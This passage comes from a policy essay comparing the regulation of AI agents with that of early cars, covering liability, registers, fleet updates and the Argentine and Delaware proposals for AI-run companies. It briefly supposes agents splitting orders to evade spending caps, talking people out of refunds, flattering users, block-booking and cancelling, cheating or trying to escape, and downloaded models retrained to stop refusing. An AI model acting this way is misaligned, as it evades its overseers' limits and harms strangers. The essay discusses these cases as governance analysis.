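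Rules that require AI developers to report incidents mainly cover the most serious cases. Since January 2026, California has required large developers of advanced AI to report critical safety incidents, defined mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk, to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The European Union requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office. Neither rule produces a count of ordinary damage by agents. The record for driverless cars is fuller because American regulators have required companies to report crashes involving them since 2021, and the largest operator publishes its mileage.

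There is also no agreed measure of agents' activity equivalent to miles driven. Cloudflare's count of crawling on behalf of users grew fifteenfold in 2025. If agents' activity grew that much in a year and reported harm doubled, harm per action would fall by 87%, but the average website owner's risk would double. Operators could publish the number of actions their agents take on other people's systems, and victims could report damage to a public body independent of the operators. Insurers' claims would provide a check. Barber relates that the engineer William Cox tested his formula for accident risk against insurers' settlements in 1927.

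Comparison also requires that governments don't all act at the same time. The National Safety Council could study driving tests in 1928 because some states had them and others didn't. A single national policy on AI, such as the one Frazier and Thierer want from Congress, might spare companies a lot of paperwork, but researchers could not compare states with the policy to states without it.

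## How far AI agents resemble cars

A rule that worked for cars will work for AI agents only if agents share the feature that made it work. Much of what was true of cars on the streets of 1910 is also true of agents on the websites of 2026, usually with some change, but a few differences are large enough to reverse the lesson.

### What carries over

Agents are faster than the people around them by a much larger margin than cars were, but they are also easier to stop. Motordom's best argument for clearing people off the road was that fast cars needed a long distance to stop. An agent about to make a payment can wait an hour without endangering anybody, so this argument largely does not apply to agents.

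Like early cars, AI agents can harm people who never chose to deal with them, as the Hugging Face breach showed, and their principals keep most of the gain while strangers bear part of the risk. But a shop may make a sale to a visiting agent, while a walker got nothing from a passing car. A shop that hopes for a sale will put up with some trouble, which is one reason to leave dealings between shops and agents to ordinary contracts.

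Many firms make AI agents, just as many firms made early cars, but most agent makers build on models from a few developers. It is as if nearly all American car makers in 1908 had bought their engines from the same few suppliers. Governments can reach so few developers fairly easily, which makes it more practical to hold them liable. However, one developer's mistake also affects more agents.

People and AI agents will probably share websites for a long time, as walkers, horses and cars shared streets. Horses disappeared from cities within a few decades, but walkers stayed. People who hand their errands to agents may leave the web like the horses left the streets, leaving those who still do things for themselves as a minority that site owners could neglect.

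### Six relations between people and agents

Of the vehicles on the road, driverless cars are the most like AI agents. Lorente, Oueslati and Staes-Polet (2026) compare the two in *Relational Archetypes* to classify how people and agents deal with each other. They take four kinds of relation from a survey of 291 papers on how people use generative AI, and add competition and confrontation from research on driving.

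| Relation | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The person receives the result without dealing with the agent | An agent filters email notifications in the background |
| Deterministic | Fixed instructions decide the result | An agent makes regular backups of email |
| Assistive | The agent supports the person's own work | An agent summarises meetings |
| Cooperative | Both contribute to the result | An agent analyses data while an expert guides it |
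| Competitive | Their goals interfere with each other | A coding agent does work that junior programmers would have done |
| Confrontational | The conflict becomes a dispute | An agent deletes a comment against its writer's will |

The same machine can have several of these relations at once. A driverless taxi assists its passenger and competes with the taxi driver who would have had the fare. Satisfied users are therefore poor evidence that agents do no harm, just as a survey of motorists in 1920 would have missed the harm to children in the road. Pedestrians' experience of early cars is most useful for understanding competition and confrontation, where the person affected is usually not the agent's user.

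Lorente and colleagues call the scheme preliminary and have not yet tested it. None of its six relations is a good fit for the owner of a small website who pays to serve agents without noticing them, and much of the burden that agents impose is of this kind.

### Copies and updates

A court could take a dangerous driver off the road by suspending his licence. If a court bans an agent, the operator can start an identical copy under another name in seconds. A suspension therefore has to apply to the operator, and a register that lists agents without their operators is less useful. Hadfield and colleagues also want identifiers to record an agent's ancestry, so that a ban would still apply after the agent is copied, split or merged.

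Right-of-way conventions are less likely to grow from use if AI agents can return as strangers, because those conventions depend on cheaters usually having to face the people they cheated. In a repeated game that people played with GPT-5.2, cooperation was worthwhile only when another round was likely enough. An agent that cheats a shop and comes back unrecognized doesn't risk losing the shop's future cooperation.

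By testing one copy of an agent, though, the state can learn something about every identical copy, whereas a driving test covered only one driver. This strengthens the case for licensing agents, as long as the copies stay identical and do similar work.

Copies of an AI agent may not stay identical to the version that passed testing, because a developer can change all of them overnight. Hadfield and colleagues propose *model deployment cards*, regular reports by a developer on how its models behave in use, including how often they cheat or try to escape. Developers already have most of the data needed for these reports. A quarterly card, for example, would be a useful supplement to testing before release, although a model can change several times in three months.

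Of the differences between AI agents and early cars, fleet-wide updates most weaken the case that websites and habits should adapt to the machines. When Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses, the company recalled its software and could send one new version to every car. Motordom needed more than a decade of printed cards, clowns and arrests to change how city people crossed the road. Drivers in the 1920s were about as hard to teach as walkers, so it was arguable which side should learn. Today a developer can teach a million agents to wait thirty seconds between pages more easily than anyone can teach a million site owners to defend themselves.

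### Talk, evasion and money

The speed governor proposed in Cincinnati would have held a car to 25 miles per hour however much its driver wanted to go faster. But an AI agent limited to £50 per purchase can split a £200 order into four, perhaps only to complete the job. Fixed limits are therefore less reliable for agents than for cars. Strict liability is more reliable because it depends on the harm done, not on which rule the agent got around.

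Agents can also talk, unlike cars. Talking helps conventions form, as it did in the games with GPT-5.2, but an agent that can persuade people to cooperate can also persuade them to give up something they are entitled to. For example, a hotel's agent might persuade a tired guest to accept a voucher instead of the refund she was owed, and the hotel's records would show that she agreed.

AI agents more often harm people's money or information than their bodies. Suppose an agent reserves every table in a restaurant for Saturday, to keep its principal's options open, and cancels at six that evening. The owner loses £2,000 of trade, but nobody is hurt and nothing is broken. Under English and American negligence law, courts usually award no damages for purely financial loss, so the owner would probably recover nothing unless the booking terms gave him a claim. To protect him, judges would have to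 abandon a rule they have defended for over a century, which is a larger step than extending the law on poison to cars.

However, insurance works well for financial losses. A payment of £2,000 would make up for the restaurant's lost evening, whereas no payment could have made up for the death of Mrs. Lewis's son. A scheme of fixed payments without proof of fault is therefore more attractive for agents than it was for cars. It would help less if an agent published someone's medical records, because the people who read them can't be made to forget them.

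### Owners and borders

Nantucket could keep cars out because it was an island with a local government that wanted to, and very few places did the same. A website's owner can charge agents, give them a separate entrance, or turn them away without asking a legislature. This control is the best reason to expect more from markets online than on the street. It also leaves less room for conventions to develop through use, since the owner can announce who goes first.

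Site owners can exclude only the agents they recognise, and agents that use ordinary browsers are hard to recognise. Some online spaces are also more like streets than shops. A city's housing office can't sensibly refuse an application just because an agent filled in the form, since the applicant may be blind. But its staff would then have to read every application, including forty speculative ones from someone else's agent. Public offices therefore need rules that a shop could do without, such as one application per household.

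Cars crossed borders slowly and in view of officials. In 1909 European governments agreed in Paris on an international certificate for motorists and an oval plate with letters showing the car's home country, which customs officers could check at the frontier. An agent running on a computer in one country can open an account in another without any official checking it. This makes national registers less effective and lawsuits less of a threat, because the defendant may be beyond the court's reach. The case for adaptation is stronger as a result, since a site's own defences work regardless of the agent's home country.

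Payments are the closest thing agents have to a border crossing, because a bank or card company can ask who is behind an agent before moving money. Hadfield and colleagues discuss limiting the transactions agents may make and freezing the accounts of rogue ones. They worry that strict limits would drive agents to cryptocurrencies, where there is no identity check and nobody can reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train their agents to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person authorises it. An honest developer could do this quickly, but someone running a downloaded model could train it to stop refusing.

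### Months instead of decades

By Cloudflare's count, web crawling on behalf of users grew as much in 2025 alone as American car registrations did in the seven or so years after 1900. Courts do not speed up to match such growth. *Commuting to Mars*, by the law professor Ryan Calo, describes a 1928 case in which the Washington Supreme Court found that a county was not negligent for having a guardrail that could stop a horse-drawn cart but not a car. Forty years later the same court sent a similar case to a jury, reasoning that materials had become stronger and cheaper.

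A delay of that length was bad enough with cars, and for agents it would cover many generations of the technology. This is a serious problem for the view that ordinary law will adapt. Detailed statutes have trouble too, since a limit written for this year's agents may make no sense for next year's. Registers, duties to keep records and compulsory insurance suit this pace better because they stay useful while the machines change, as Britain's number plates outlasted its speed limits.

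### What a name takes for granted

Calo was replying to Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, two specialists in accident law. They had proposed that once about a quarter of registered vehicles could drive themselves, a national law should replace state law and make manufacturers pay, through a compulsory fund, for all the injuries those vehicles caused. Calo found the plan sensible for cars as people use them now. But he objected that it assumed families would go on owning and insuring their own cars, whereas the leading companies wanted to run fleets. Waymo's taxis suggest that his doubt was reasonable, since Waymo both develops the driving system and operates the service.

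He also recalled that in the 1990s the US Department of Transportation wrongly expected the intelligence to be mostly in the road, with cars following virtual rails, and that it paid for a demonstration in California in 1997. A liability law written for that system would have been of limited use for today's cars, which make their own decisions.

Calo also objects to the label "driverless car". Driverless cars depend on better sensors and software that recognises patterns, which engineers also put into drones, delivery carts and surgical robots. If courts can't understand the design of a driverless car, they will have the same trouble with these other machines, so a special scheme for cars alone needs a justification. He asks legal scholars to state which technology they mean and how they expect it to develop.

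The term "AI agent" has the same weakness. A law about agents would not have covered many of the worthless reports that exhausted curl's volunteers, because people had pasted them in from chatbots. Lawmakers who want to protect such volunteers should regulate mass submissions, whatever produced them.

Other comparisons also determine part of the answer in advance. The AI governance scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 review, *AI Is Like…*, and described how they influence research, political agendas, legislation and court rulings. In the case between Amazon and Perplexity, for example, Amazon compared the shopping assistant to a lockpick, which would make its use a break-in, while the appeals judges treated it as the shopper's tool and so attributed the visit to her. Kyle Graham found that judges chose early analogies for cars by appearance. The two analogies for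 the shopping assistant at least describe what the software does, but they still lead to opposite results.

Comparing AI agents to cars draws attention to collisions between strangers, and so to speed, identification and compensation. The comparison is little help with an agent that gradually takes over a junior programmer's job, or one that flatters its own user into bad decisions. It also suggests that a person must be in charge, since every early car had a driver. Two governments are considering companies that would not need a person in charge.

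### Should an agent's company answer for it?

A *legal person*, such as a company, can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Nobody suggested making cars legal persons. Maritime law comes closer to treating a vehicle as one by letting a claimant sue a ship. This is useful mainly because a court can seize and sell the ship when its owner is abroad. A copy of an agent may be worth nothing to a creditor, so a legal person run by an agent needs money of its own to pay claims.

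In May 2026, President Javier Milei of Argentina sent the Senate a bill that would create a category for businesses operated by AI (PYMNTS, *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, 2026). The category is part of a proposed replacement for the 1972 companies law. Muñoz reports objections over liability, state control, money laundering and jobs (*Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA*, 2026). Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation, told senators there was no reason to think such companies would be less safe (Ybarra, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*, 2026).

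The July version was more cautious than its publicity, since it still required a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability (Stanciuc, *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, 2026). Such a promoter would be much like a German keeper. In August the government decided to amend the bill, mainly its rules on automated companies (El Día, *Reformar las reformas*, 2026). In late September, while the measure was still a bill, Milei promised AI companies limited liability in speeches in New York, including one at the United Nations, according to El Mostrador's *Milei y su plan de crear un “laboratorio de impunidad artificial”* (2026). For anyone such a company injures, the change from unlimited to limited liability would matter more than whether a human sits on its board.

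Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, has a draft bill to create Artificial Intelligence Companies (AICs). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on 19 November that nobody had yet introduced the bill in the legislature. Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, expects that to happen next year. Each AIC would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager, and the agent would have to record every action it took (*An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code*, Delaware General Assembly, 2026). A committee of officials, lawyers and technologists would admit companies to a 30-month trial, which would exclude banking.

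The draft handles some of the differences between agents and cars well. The company stays the same when its owner retrains or replaces the agent, so a creditor need not know which copy signed the contract. The law would presume that an agent intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. This addresses Paul Ohm's complaint that hacking laws often require proof of a human culprit's intent, though a state presumption would probably not apply in a federal hacking case.

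The protection for owners is harder to assess. Suppose an AIC has $200,000 in cash and no debts, and the state requires a minimum capital of $100,000. Its agent destroys a stranger's database, causing a loss of $3 million. The company had enough capital when the agent acted, so the owner is not liable as the agent's principal, and the stranger can collect at most $200,000. But the draft also obliges the owner to keep the company's assets above its liabilities plus the minimum, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would make the owner add at least $2.9 million, leaving almost no protection. Another section makes the company alone responsible for its debts. Victims should not have to wait for courts to decide which provision prevails.

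In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that an AIC gives the law a defined party to hold liable for damages, and that without one autonomous commerce will move offshore, beyond the reach of any court. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the industry side of the project, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state. Hadfield and colleagues add that businesses may refuse to deal with agents they cannot sue for breach of contract. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the state's AI committee, says that agents already make transactions and that nobody is clearly accountable when these go wrong.

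The offshore argument is weak, because an operator who wants to escape the courts would not apply to a committee that includes the attorney general. It is also not clear that agents need legal personhood to do business. An agent called Luna has managed a shop in San Francisco since April, choosing stock, setting prices and hiring staff, without any new kind of company. Hadfield and colleagues point out that people can already be held to account through accident law, property law and existing companies, and that an owner could use a new legal person to avoid liability. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, called the protection excessively generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). On 26 October James Comer, who chairs the Oversight Committee of the US House of Representatives, asked the governor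 for the plan's safety assessments and warned that his inquiry could lead to federal limits on state AI schemes.

Delaware also has an interest in the answer because company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez has said a new kind of company would be a huge benefit. She and Nay promise a trial "in daylight", but the draft would exempt many of the companies' records from the state's freedom of information law.

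The draft's definition of an agent creates a further problem, because it covers software that acts "without routine human supervision or intervention". An owner who approved each large payment might therefore fall outside the scheme, while one who stopped checking would qualify for its protection.

Limited liability is easiest to justify when the people who bear the loss chose to trade with the company. A timber merchant can see the letters AIC in the company's name, and sandbox companies must tell the businesses they deal with that they are taking part in a test, so he can ask for payment in advance. The stranger whose database was ruined had no such choice, just as a child in the road could not check a motorist's bank balance. Delaware could keep most of its draft and still make the owner liable to strangers, as a keeper is.
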